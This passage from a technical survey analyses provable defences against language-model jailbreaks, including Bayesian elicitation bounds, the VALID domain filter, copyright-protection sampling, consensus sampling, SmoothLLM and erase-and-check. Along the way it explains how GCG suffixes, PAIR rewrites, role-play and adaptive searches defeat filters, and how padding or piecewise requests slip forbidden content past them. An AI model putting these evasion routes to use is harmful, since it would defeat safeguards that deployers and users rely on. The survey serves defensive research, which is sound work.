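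Experiments on small, controlled tasks give this qualified support. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) trained models on mixtures of tasks in three settings and found that their behavior matched a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors, with weights that followed the evidence. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) showed models sequences of biased coin flips. Three examples noticeably improved the models' predictions, but even after 100, the predictions did not fully match the coin's true bias.

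*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) concludes that it is not. After seeing data whose order doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner must make the same prediction, on average, for the next item as for a much later one. Otherwise it would be learning from its own guesses. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this condition in some settings, where their predictions drifted as they generated more items.

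That result rules out the simple view that a model treats examples as independent draws from one unknown distribution. The mixture argument still holds, because P₋ and P₊ may be any distributions over text, including ones in which order matters and predictions drift. The argument requires α to be positive and the evidence to keep growing.

### When the bad part has no weight

If α is zero, Theorem 1 guarantees nothing. This can happen even though language models give every token some positive probability, because a positive probability of bad behavior does not ensure that α is positive.

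The theorem requires bad behavior to persist, so that one bad sentence makes the next more likely. A model that writes a bad sentence 1% of the time, whatever came before, doesn't meet this condition. If P₋ is a writer who produces only bad sentences, its weight α can be at most 1% to account for one bad sentence, 0.01% for two in a row, and 0.01ⁿ for n in a row. Only a weight of zero satisfies this limit at every length. No prompt makes this model worse, even though it regularly writes bad sentences.

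Some evidence suggests that models do have such traits. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on text written in a particular character produces coherent changes that persist across contexts and leave general abilities intact. The paper concludes that misalignment of this kind is a disposition the model acquires rather than a collection of separate mistakes. The S-shaped curves for suppressed personas also suggest that models have such traits.

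Training may not remove a bad trait completely. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealized model in which reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of fixed parts. It proves that the weight of every part with less than the highest reward approaches zero, but only in the limit of endless training. For two parts whose rewards differ by Δ, solving the paper's equation shows that the worse part's weight, α, eventually falls like 1/(2Δt), where t is the training time. Doubling the training time then halves α, which adds ln(2)/β to the sufficient prompt length, or about a seventh of a sentence at β = 5. Real training also changes the parts themselves, so it might do better or worse than this.

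Reward can also fail to distinguish a good part from a bad one. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small model to answer as either of two characters. One answered questions with label A correctly and refused those with label B, and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on label A alone raised accuracy on label A from 40% to 63% and lowered it on label B from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical. Only the character that refused label B had survived. They built this model to fail, so the result shows that such a failure can happen, not how often it does. Such training would also take no weight from a part that behaves well on every training prompt but badly on hostile ones.

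Short prompts offer less protection than the formula suggests. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model, because a smaller α requires a longer prompt. But their formula gives a length that is enough to elicit harmful text, and a shorter prompt may also work, because β is a lower limit on the average evidence per sentence and an unusual sentence may carry far more. To guarantee safety with a length limit, a deployer would also need a cap on the evidence that any allowed sentence could provide. If no sentence could supply more than 20 nats and α were e⁻³⁰, a one-sentence limit would keep the bad part's weight below 0.005%. Nobody has established such a cap for a real model, and a one-sentence limit would make most chatbots useless.

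### Whether an attacker can find the prompt

Theorem 1 proves that such a prompt exists, but not that anyone can find it. Suppose the bad part begins every sentence with a secret 128-bit password, which the good part would write only by chance. One sentence with the password provides about 89 nats of evidence, more than enough to bring out the bad part even at α = e⁻³⁰. But an attacker guessing the password would need around 10³⁸ attempts, unless the model's responses revealed when part of a guess was right.

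Wolf and colleagues address this with a further theorem, which shows that most prompts sampled from P₋ work if they are long enough. With the values from their Llama test, the theorem implies that a sample of just over five sentences succeeds at least 90% of the time. The attacker still needs a way to sample from P₋. Wolf and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the real P₋, but suggest their fine-tuned model as a practical substitute.

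Anyone who can fine-tune a copy of a model into a badly behaved one already has a model that produces harmful text, and has no need to jailbreak the original. The copy is more useful as a stand-in for a different, closed model, if the prompts it writes also work on that model. Hu and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, found that prompts can transfer between models, though they used a different method to generate the prompts.

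Bad personas also differ from passwords in that people know what they sound like. Someone who has read abusive or fraudulent text can imitate it without access to the model, and the prompt only needs to be much more likely under P₋ than under P₊. To rely on such prompts being hard to find, a deployer would have to prove that every prompt that works is as hard to find as a password, including those in ordinary language.

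## Limiting what can be said whatever the prompt

A deployer doesn't need to know which prompts an attacker can find if a limit on the model's responses holds for every prompt. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove such a limit for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. They call it domain certification. The proof doesn't assume that the model predicts well, so it still holds for prompts whose most accurate continuation would be harmful.

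### The algorithm and its proof

Let L now be the deployed language model, and L(y|x) the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. The deployer trains a second model, the guide G, only on permitted text. The guide never receives the prompt. It assigns each response y a probability G(y), which is high for responses that resemble permitted text.

The algorithm, called VALID, works as follows:

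1. Draw a response y from L and count its tokens, N.
2. Release y if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most kN, where k is a threshold fixed in advance.
3. Otherwise discard y and draw again. After T failed attempts, abstain.

In an artificial example from Emde and colleagues, L gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token a probability of 0.05 in a permitted response and 0.01 in a forbidden one. The log ratio is 1 bit per token for permitted responses and 3.3 bits for forbidden ones, so k = 2 separates them at any length. A threshold that didn't grow with N would fail, because a permitted response of 100 tokens totals 100 bits, while a forbidden one of 20 tokens totals only 66.

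Write M(y|x) for the probability that the whole system releases y. If L(y|x) is greater than 2^(kN) · G(y), the test rejects y on every attempt, so M(y|x) is zero. Otherwise, each attempt draws y with a probability of at most 2^(kN) · G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the union bound gives

M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt x does not appear on the right side of the bound. The proof never averages over prompts, so it needs no prompt distribution, random sample or tolerated failure chance δ. It also does not restrict x to small edits of a known prompt. The bound holds even if the attacker has studied both models and searched for the worst possible x. The bound does require every response to go through the filter, so it offers no protection if attackers can run their own copy of L.

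Jailbreaks usually work by making a forbidden response more likely, but VALID rejects a response that becomes too likely. In the example, a forbidden response of 20 tokens has G(y) = 10⁻⁴⁰, so with k = 2 and one attempt the bound is about 10⁻²⁸. If a prompt raises L's probability for that response to 10⁻²⁰, or even to 1, VALID always rejects it. The attacker's best prompt raises the probability only to the rejection threshold, and the response then appears about once in 10²⁸ tries.

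### The origin in copyright protection

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) introduced this idea to stop a model from reproducing a copyrighted work in its training data. It compares the model with a safe model trained without that work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt, its probability of giving any particular response is at most 2^k times the safe model's. The same bound then applies to any set of responses, including all those that closely resemble the work. A safe model would reproduce a long work only by an extraordinary coincidence, so the protected model would rarely do so either.

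Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much compute. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If a work appears only once in the data, one of these models was trained without it. Their algorithm, CP-k, samples responses from an ordinary model and outputs the first one whose probability under that model is at most 2^k times its probability under each of the other two.

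One difference between VALID and CP-k that matters against an attacker is that the safe models in CP-k receive the prompt, while VALID withholds it from the guide. If a user pastes in a text and asks for a copy, even a safe model that sees the prompt will supply one. Vyas and colleagues find this acceptable, since a word processor also lets people paste text. It is harder to accept for a deployer who wants to keep a chatbot off a forbidden topic.

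Second, CP-k keeps drawing until a response passes. If a share ν of responses to a prompt pass, the bound grows by a factor of 1/ν, so an attacker could look for prompts where ν is tiny. VALID stops after T attempts, so the corresponding factor never exceeds T.

### One string or a whole set

Emde and colleagues' inequality limits the probability of one exact string. A deployer would rather limit the total probability of the set F of all forbidden responses. Adding up the inequality over the strings in F that have N tokens gives

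M(F|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(F)

With k = 4, N = 100 and T = 1, the factor in front of G(F) is 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. The bound is vacuous unless the guide's total probability for all these strings is below 2⁻⁴⁰⁰.

Even a strict limit on the probability of each response can allow a system to give a forbidden response every time. Suppose that F contains 2¹⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens, with two possible words at each position, and that some prompt makes L choose evenly among them. Each response then has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, under L. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1/32, then G(y) is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ for every response in F, and G(F) is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. The log ratio for each response is 400 bits, which equals kN, so the filter releases all of them. The system therefore always gives a forbidden response to this prompt, although no single response has a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

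Real language also has many ways to say the same thing, and each extra wording tends to lower the probability of any one version. A prompt that leads to varied wording can therefore help a forbidden response pass.

Nobody can verify by sampling that G(F) is below 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹²⁰. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a sample contains no failures, we cannot tell whether their probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Researchers are developing better estimators, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as an example of the range such methods should cover, which is still more than 100 orders of magnitude too high.

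Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum over F is intractable, because F is enormous and hard to describe. They instead certify the worst string in a finite test set D of forbidden responses:

ε = the largest value of T · 2^(kN) · G(y) among the strings y in D

No prompt can make the system give any particular string in D with a probability above ε. For an example service that answers 10 requests per second and can tolerate one response from D per year, they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. This would be enough if D held only a few strings. But the service answers about 315 million requests a year, so if D held 1,000 strings, each with probability ε, attackers could obtain about 300 of these responses a year. To cover the whole of D, the deployer should divide ε by the number of strings.

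The deployer can calculate a bound for a forbidden response outside D once someone writes the response down, but that bound may be higher than ε. If D were a random sample of 3,000 strings from some distribution of forbidden responses, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of further draws would have a bound above ε. This again assumes random sampling, now of responses instead of prompts, and attackers can violate that assumption by choosing which response to pursue.

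### What the experiments found

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains:

| Permitted domain | Main model L | Parameters in guide G | Forbidden test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 33.7 million | Film reviews, an old Bible and a reading-comprehension dataset |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 109.3 million | The same, plus newsgroup posts on other topics |
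| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 184 million | Answers to general-knowledge questions |

For the first two domains, they split 256-token passages in half, using the first half as the prompt and the second as the response. They trained the medical guide on about 200,000 question–answer pairs from PubMedQA, a biomedical research dataset, and on L's responses to PubMedQA questions. Training it took about two hours on eight H100 processors.

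They first set k so that the filter rejected 10% of permitted test responses. In all three domains, 95% of the forbidden test responses then had individual bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, the median bound was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability that L alone gave the same response after an ordinary prompt. This ratio probably understates the improvement, because an attacker could find prompts that make L much more likely to give the response.

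These figures describe typical strings, but ε depends on the worst one. In the medical test, lowering ε to 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of permitted responses. The researchers also made the test set easier by removing answers that could belong to either domain, such as "10 million people every year", and by focusing on responses of at least 10 tokens. In the computer science test, they reported the 99.99th percentile of the probabilities instead of the maximum, because a few strings of repeated or random text had very high probabilities.

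The filter lowered scores moderately on PubMedQA, the benchmark that most resembled the guide's training data. Without a filter, L answered 73.4% of the test questions correctly. The score fell to 66.7% with ε at 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with ε at 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted as correct if L picked the right option (yes, no or maybe) and the filter accepted a reference answer written out in full. The score therefore doesn't directly measure how often the complete system would write a correct answer and release it.

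The results were much worse on the medical questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The score was 37.1% at ε = 1, where the certificate guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. With a looser threshold, the score was 65%, but the bound on the worst test string was above 1. The MMLU questions are on the permitted subject but look different from PubMedQA's, and Emde and colleagues think training the guide on questions like MMLU's would help considerably.

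Allowing more attempts reduces false rejections and weakens the certificate only slightly. Five attempts roughly halved the false rejection rate at thresholds above 2 and raised the bound fivefold. But this works only if L's responses vary, since a model that repeats a rejected response will fail the test again.

A larger guide helped up to a point. At a false rejection rate of 10%, the probability of forbidden responses fell by a median factor of 10²⁴ with a guide of 27 million parameters, 10³⁵ with 60 million and 10³³ with 184 million. The researchers suspect that the largest guide overfitted its limited training data.

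The system uses L because a small model trained only on permitted text, though perhaps safer, would be less capable. Emde and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which models sort sequences of numbers. A model of the guide's size, trained with access to the prompts, produced valid sequences 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for a larger general model. The filter lets a deployer keep most of the larger model's ability, even though the guide is too weak to do the task well itself.

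### Where the guide is too weak

The certificate depends on the guide giving forbidden text a very low probability. At k = 4, the bound for a string is vacuous if the geometric mean of the guide's probabilities for its tokens is 1/16 or more. The method therefore suits narrow domains. A guide for a medical chatbot, for example, can easily give low probabilities to instructions for tax fraud. A guide for a general assistant would have to learn from chemistry lessons, security manuals and crime fiction, which share much of their wording with harmful responses.

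It also offers little protection against harmful advice within a narrow domain. A medical answer that recommends ten times the correct dose may differ from a good answer by one token. Even if the guide assigns that token a probability 1,000 times lower than the correct one, this adds only 10 bits to the log ratio, while a response of 100 tokens has an allowance of 400 bits at k = 4. Emde and colleagues expect VALID to keep a model from discussing forbidden topics, but not to make its advice on permitted topics safe.

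Because the guide does not take the question into account, it can also approve an answer that is reasonable only for a different question. In an example from the paper, a tax chatbot may say "Once a year" when asked how often to file a tax report, but the filter could accept the same answer when someone asks how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the guide has more information to use. Screening the prompt, which a later section covers, might also catch the shower question.

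Withholding the prompt from the guide also makes a useful set-level bound hard to get. If a system always answers and satisfies M(y|x) ≤ C · G(y) for every prompt and response, the KL divergence from its responses to the guide's is at most log₂ C bits at every prompt. Its responses therefore carry at most log₂ C bits of information about the prompt on average.

With C = 1,000, a deployer could get a set-level guarantee from a realistic test of the guide. But the responses would then carry only about 10 bits of information about the question, enough to choose one of about a thousand stock answers. VALID's factor of 2⁴⁰⁰ allows 400 bits, which is enough for a detailed reply to an unusual question but makes the set-level bound vacuous.

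### Long responses and repeated questions

The certificate for a single string gets stronger as the string grows if the guide's average probability per token is below 2^(−k), because the bound then shrinks exponentially. But the filter tests only the average over a whole response, so a response containing a forbidden passage can pass if it also contains enough permitted text.

Suppose a response has 300 permitted tokens with a log ratio of 1 bit each and 100 forbidden tokens with 12 bits each, for a total of 1,500 bits. At k = 4 bits per token, the allowance for 400 tokens is 1,600 bits, so the filter releases the response. It would have rejected the forbidden passage alone, because 1,200 bits exceeds that passage's allowance of 400. A deployer could also test every stretch of 50 tokens, but this would reject more permitted answers.

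The certificate applies to one response at a time. If an attacker sends m prompts to obtain one particular string, the chance of success is at most m times the single-response bound. But the attacker may instead ask for the content in pieces and assemble them, which this bound does not cover. Near access-freeness similarly gives no guarantee for a user who sends many prompts. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy that definition and still enable verbatim copying.

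### Set-level limits from models that receive the prompt

Other methods get useful set-level bounds by giving the reference model the prompt. Its responses then already address the question, so the system doesn't have to depart as far from it to be useful. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, analyzes a simple version. The system draws n responses from a safe model S and releases one of them, chosen by any rule. As with an attacker who keeps one of N random prompts, choosing among the draws can multiply a probability by at most their number:

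M(F|x) ≤ n · S(F|x)

The factor n doesn't grow with the length of the response, so a deployer can check the bound by sampling. If n = 64 and 19,200 draws from S at some prompt x include no forbidden response, then with 95% confidence S(F|x) is at most 3/19,200 and the system gives a forbidden response to x at most 1% of the time.

That test covers only the prompt at which the deployer sampled. A guarantee for every prompt requires S(F|x) to be low at every x, including the one the attacker chooses. This is plausible for a long novel that the safe model was not trained on. It is less certain for dangerous instructions, because the safe model may work them out from general knowledge or from hints in the prompt. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* notes that, even for copyright, near access-freeness gives no guarantee when the prompt draws on a work's ideas.

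Selection also can't supply knowledge that the safe model lacks. Vijayavallabh used Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text. Taking a majority vote among 32 draws raised its score on grade-school math problems from 32.0% to 54.6%. But on trivia questions, selection scored only 19.0%, compared with 61.8% for a competing method that in practice served a stronger, unvetted model. Producing 64 draws took about 22 times as much computing capacity as the competing method on a server that ran only the safe model.

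*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) introduced that competing method. At each token, it blends the predictions of a safe model with those of a stronger one, keeping the KL divergence from the safe model within a budget. Any unused budget carries over to later tokens. The method closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the stronger model and the safe one. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model, generation took about 1.1 times as long.

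The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. At 3 nats per token, a 200-token response has a budget of 600 nats. The safe model assigns a typical protected passage of 50 tokens a probability of about e⁻¹⁶⁰, so by the two-outcome inequality for KL divergence, any budget of 160 nats or more allows the system to reproduce that passage every time. Vijayavallabh found the guarantee vacuous for all 758 protected passages tested.

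A budget of 0.5 nats per token still allows the typical passage to appear 63% of the time, and language-model judges rated the blended output no better than the safe model's own. Selecting from 64 draws instead limits the probability of that passage to about 10⁻⁶⁸. In practice, anchored decoding began to reproduce passages only at budgets well above the one where its guarantee for a 50-token passage became vacuous, so it may prevent copying that its theorem doesn't rule out.

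Both methods require the deployer to know which model is safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, remove that requirement. Suppose that a deployer has m models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws a response y. It releases y with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give y) / (average of all m)

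If no response passes in R rounds, it abstains. The chance of drawing and releasing y in one round works out to exactly the average of the s lowest probabilities. This can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whichever they are. Adding up over all forbidden responses and all rounds gives

M(F|x) ≤ R · (average probability of F under the s safe models)

If three of five models are safe, with each giving a forbidden response one time in a million, and R is 10, the system gives one at most once in 100,000 times. This bound holds however an attacker designs the other two models. It also holds for every set F at once, so nobody has to list what F contains.

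The algorithm abstains more often when the models agree less. If each round releases a response with probability Z, the algorithm abstains with probability (1−Z)^R. For R = 10, that is 0.1% if Z is 0.5 but 90% if Z is 0.01. Separately trained models often word long answers differently, so Z can be very small even when all of them are safe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reduces abstention with a variant that, when every candidate has been rejected, flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or release one of them. The proof above covers only accepted responses, so these extra releases need a separate safety argument.

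Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than m − s models to defeat it with a backdoor, but a single jailbreak often works on many models without any tampering. If a prompt makes the three safe models give forbidden responses half the time, the bound with R = 10 is 5, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

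## Attackers confined to a fixed set of edits

Other guarantees restrict the attacker instead of the response. Many automated attacks only add a short string to a harmful request and leave its wording unchanged. If attackers can do nothing else, random sampling becomes useful again, because the requests can still come from a fixed distribution even though the added strings do not.

### Robust risk

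Suppose that requests arrive as random draws, and that an attacker may edit each one before the model receives it. The attacker must choose the edited version from a set U(x), which the analyst fixes in advance for every request x. For suffix attacks, U(x) could contain x followed by any 20 tokens. The robust risk is the average loss when the attacker always makes the worst choice:

robust risk = average over requests x of (the highest loss at any z in U(x))

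If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, a request counts as a failure when any of its edited versions makes the model fail.

Only the request x has to be drawn i.i.d. The attacker can study the trained model and the request, try every edit, and pick the best one. The guarantee doesn't depend on the density ratio of the edited prompt, so it can cover a suffix that the certified distribution would almost never produce.

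The guarantee is still an average over requests, so Goodfellow's objection about attackers who choose the starting image also applies. If the robust risk is 5%, an attacker who will accept any harmful answer can look for one of the 5% of requests that are vulnerable.

### Learning a robust rule

Without an attacker, a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable from random examples exactly when its VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way) is finite. A learner can then succeed by picking the rule in the class with the fewest training errors. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that this method can fail when an attacker may edit the inputs, even if the VC dimension is 1.

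The counterexample works for any sample size m. In terms of a safety filter, there are 3m harmful requests whose sets of edited versions don't overlap. Every rule in the class flags all the unedited requests, but for m of them it misses one edited version. No two rules miss the same edited version. The source uses only 2m of the requests, and some rule is robust on all of those. After m examples, the learner can discard rules that fail on requests it has seen, but the examples don't show which of the remaining requests the source uses. Averaged over the possible sources, any rule it picks has a robust risk of at least 25%. Combining such examples for every m gives a single class in which no amount of data is enough.

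A learner allowed to use a predictor from outside the class can solve the counterexample without any data. It follows the majority vote of any three rules. At most one of the three is wrong about any edited request, so the majority is always right.

Montasser and colleagues prove that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable against any edit sets, if the learner may output a rule outside the class. Their algorithm trains many rules on small subsets of the sample and has them vote. It chooses the subsets so that at least five-ninths of the rules are right on every edited version of every training request. A small part of the sample is enough to reconstruct the vote, which is why its success carries over to new requests. The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

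Finite edit sets are easier to handle. Montasser (2023) shows in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* that the VC dimension of the worst-case losses is at most a constant times the VC dimension of the class times the logarithm of the number of edits. With 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, the base-2 logarithm is about 299. A learner that must choose its predictor from the class may therefore need a few hundred times as much data, but not 10⁹⁰ times as much.

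### The arithmetic for 20-token suffixes

Suppose a developer tests a finished model on n = 10,000 random requests and wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). Let K be the number of possible suffixes, about 10⁹⁰ for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Consider first an attacker who adds the same suffix to every request. Each suffix has a true failure rate over the distribution of requests and a measured one on the test requests. Unlike with a free choice of prompt, the union bound works here, because the developer could in principle try every suffix on every test request. With 95% confidence, all K suffixes at once satisfy

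true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + √( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

ln K is about 207.5 and ln(1/δ) about 3.0. Dividing their sum by 20,000 gives 0.0105, and the square root is 0.103. The margin is therefore about 10 percentage points, even if the attacker picks the suffix after seeing all the test results.

An attacker who can choose a different suffix for each request is stronger, but the margin is smaller. The developer would take the worst result over all suffixes for each of the 10,000 test requests, then average these results. Hoeffding's inequality then applies without a union bound, so the margin is about 1.2 points, as in any test of one fixed model on 10,000 examples.

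The smaller margin doesn't always give the better bound. If every request had its own bad suffix that worked on no other request, the measured robust risk would be 100%, while no single suffix would have a measured failure rate above 0.01%. The bound for a shared suffix would then be about 10%.

Finding the worst suffix is therefore a bigger obstacle than sample size. To use either bound, the developer has to find a maximum over 10⁹⁰ suffixes, which is too many to try. The learning results above also depend on finding the worst edits of the training requests. Montasser gives algorithms that work without a description of the edit set, but some of them instead require a perfect attack procedure, which finds a successful edit whenever one exists.

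A search can miss attacks that would work, so its success rate is only a lower bound on the worst case, while a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on Llama 3 8B behind a filter that rejects improbable text. A search that ignored the filter succeeded on 8% of harmful requests. A search of the same length that targeted the model and filter together succeeded on 88%, and a longer one on 99.3%. Someone who had run only the first search might have concluded that the system was 92% robust.

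### Voting over damaged copies

Randomized smoothing, a method first developed for image classifiers, avoids the search. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of each input, runs the model on all of them, and combines the results. The attacker controls the input but not the random changes, so the defender can derive a certificate from the probabilities of those changes.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted this to jailbreaks after noticing that suffixes found by automated search are fragile. Their main test used GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that improves a suffix through repeated small substitutions. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters often made it useless. SmoothLLM therefore works as follows:

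1. Make N copies of the prompt and replace a share q of the characters in each with random ones.
2. Get the model's response to each copy, and have an automated judge decide whether it is a jailbreak.
3. Take a majority vote, and return a response that agrees with the majority.

The certificate assumes that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it works if fewer than k of its characters change and fails if k or more do. Let the prompt have m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and let M = qm be the number of characters that the defender picks in each copy. The number X that land in the suffix has a known distribution:

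probability that X = i: C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If α is the probability that one copy is harmless, then the whole defense succeeds with probability

the sum over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N of C(N, t) · α^t · (1−α)^(N−t)

For a k-unstable suffix, α is the probability that at least k suffix characters actually change. α is close to the probability that X is at least k, because a random replacement rarely matches the original character.

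Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, two models from 2023. They found that the success rate doesn't drop suddenly to zero at some k. It falls roughly exponentially and levels off above zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, their fitted curve was

success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

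They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if copies with at least k changed suffix characters succeed with probability at most ε. Counting every copy with fewer changes as a jailbreak gives

α ≥ (1−ε) · (probability that X is at least k)

In the worked example, an organization accepts ε = 5%. The fitted curve falls below 5% at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, the defender picks 24 characters, and on average 10 of them are in the suffix. The probability that at least six are in the suffix is 97.8%, so α is at least 0.929. With ten copies, the formula gives a success probability of about 99.998%. Even two copies give 99.5%, because a tie counts as safe.

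The defense also worked well in experiments against GCG. Without it, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. Robey and colleagues reduced both rates to below 1% by using more than six copies. The defense worked less well against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

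The random changes also damage ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The defender also has to generate N responses instead of one, but this is still far fewer than the roughly 256,000 queries that GCG uses to produce a suffix.

### Instability as a claim about known attacks

The formulas are theorems about random character changes, but k and ε come from experiments on suffixes found by existing attacks. No theorem rules out a suffix that still works after more character changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that users must refit the curve for each combination of model and attack. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the defender's random copies.

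Even for known attacks, the fitted ε may not be the ε used in the theorem, because (k, ε)-instability is defined for a single suffix, while the curve averages over many. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive any number of changes and the other 95% always fail after six. The average success rate after six or more changes is then 5%, as in the worked case. But the surviving suffixes succeed on every copy, so voting can't stop them, and the defense succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 99.998%. An attacker who generated 20 suffixes at random would expect one of them to survive any number of changes.

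Stronger attacks suggest that this concern applies in practice. Robey and colleagues designed an attack against SmoothLLM and found it no more effective than ordinary GCG. But when Chen and colleagues later ran their stronger search against the same defense, Vicuna refused only 62% of requests, Llama 2 refused 68% and Llama 3 refused 64%. They counted any reply without recognizable refusal wording as a successful attack, so some of the successes may be confused replies to garbled prompts. However, Robey and colleagues noticed a similar problem with automated judges in their own tests, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that the true worst-case refusal rate is even lower, because the defender's randomness makes it hard for an attacker to tell whether the search is making progress.

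### Certificates that assume nothing about the suffix

Smoothing can give a guarantee without any assumption about fragility. Chen and colleagues apply it to a detector that scores prompts from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). In one version, the defender hides each token with probability β and averages the detector's scores over the random copies. If an attacker changes d tokens of a harmful prompt, all d are hidden with probability β^d, and the detector then receives the same text as it would have without the attack. At worst, its score is zero in all other cases. Hence

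average score after the attack ≥ average score before − (1 − β^d)

Suppose the average score before the attack is 0.99 and the detector flags anything above 0.5. With β = 0.9, the certificate covers six changed tokens, since the score stays above 0.52. To cover 20, β must be about 0.967. The defender would then hide all but one or two tokens of a 50-token prompt, and the detector would still need an average score of 0.99 on the remaining tokens.

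A variant that replaces tokens with random ones does at least as well for the same starting score. With it, Chen and colleagues certified a GPT-4o detector against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt, and a Llama 3 8B detector against an average of 6.41 when changes are confined to a suffix. They also show that no method can certify more when the smoothed score is the only thing known about a detector, so a cleverer proof wouldn't improve these figures much. Certifying against more changes would require some knowledge of how the detector works.

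*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gets a much stronger result for suffixes by using the fact that the harmful request remains unchanged at the start of the prompt. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the attacker has added at most d tokens, one version is exactly the original request, so the procedure catches the attack whenever the filter flags that request on its own.

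This removes the need to take a maximum over 10⁹⁰ suffixes. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the defender runs 21 checks, and an ordinary test on unedited harmful requests bounds the robust risk. With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92% on the harmful prompts of AdvBench, a public benchmark, and the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts. With a small classifier fine-tuned on prompts from the same benchmark, the certified detection rate was 100%, and 98% of safe prompts passed.

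The 92% figure comes from 60,000 draws, with repetition, from the benchmark's prompts. That many draws average out the randomness in Llama 2's answers, but they don't show how the filter performs on requests outside the benchmark. If the filter were tested on 500 fresh harmful requests and the measured rate were the same, Hoeffding's inequality would give a detection rate of at least 86.5% with 95% confidence. Both rates apply to a single attempt, so they don't cover an attacker who resubmits a blocked prompt until Llama 2 answers differently.

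The number of checks grows quickly when the added text can be anywhere in the prompt. The defender needs about 1,000 checks to cover a single block of up to 20 added tokens inside a 50-token prompt, and more than 40 trillion if the 20 tokens can be scattered.

### Attacks that rewrite the request

Erase-and-check requires the prompt to contain the original request word for word, so it does not cover an attacker who paraphrases the request. Smoothing certificates hold only up to a certain number of changed tokens. A paraphrase of a 30-token request may change all 30, but Chen and colleagues could certify an average of only two. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's prompts lose their effect more slowly than GCG's as characters change. They attribute this to PAIR's reliance on the meaning of the text rather than an exact string.

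Role-play adds an invented setting, often hundreds of tokens long, and usually rewords the request to fit. If the request were left unchanged between two added blocks of 250 tokens each, erase-and-check could in theory find it, but it would need roughly ten billion checks. It would also flag harmless prompts, because removing the story from a novelist's question may leave only a request that looks dangerous.

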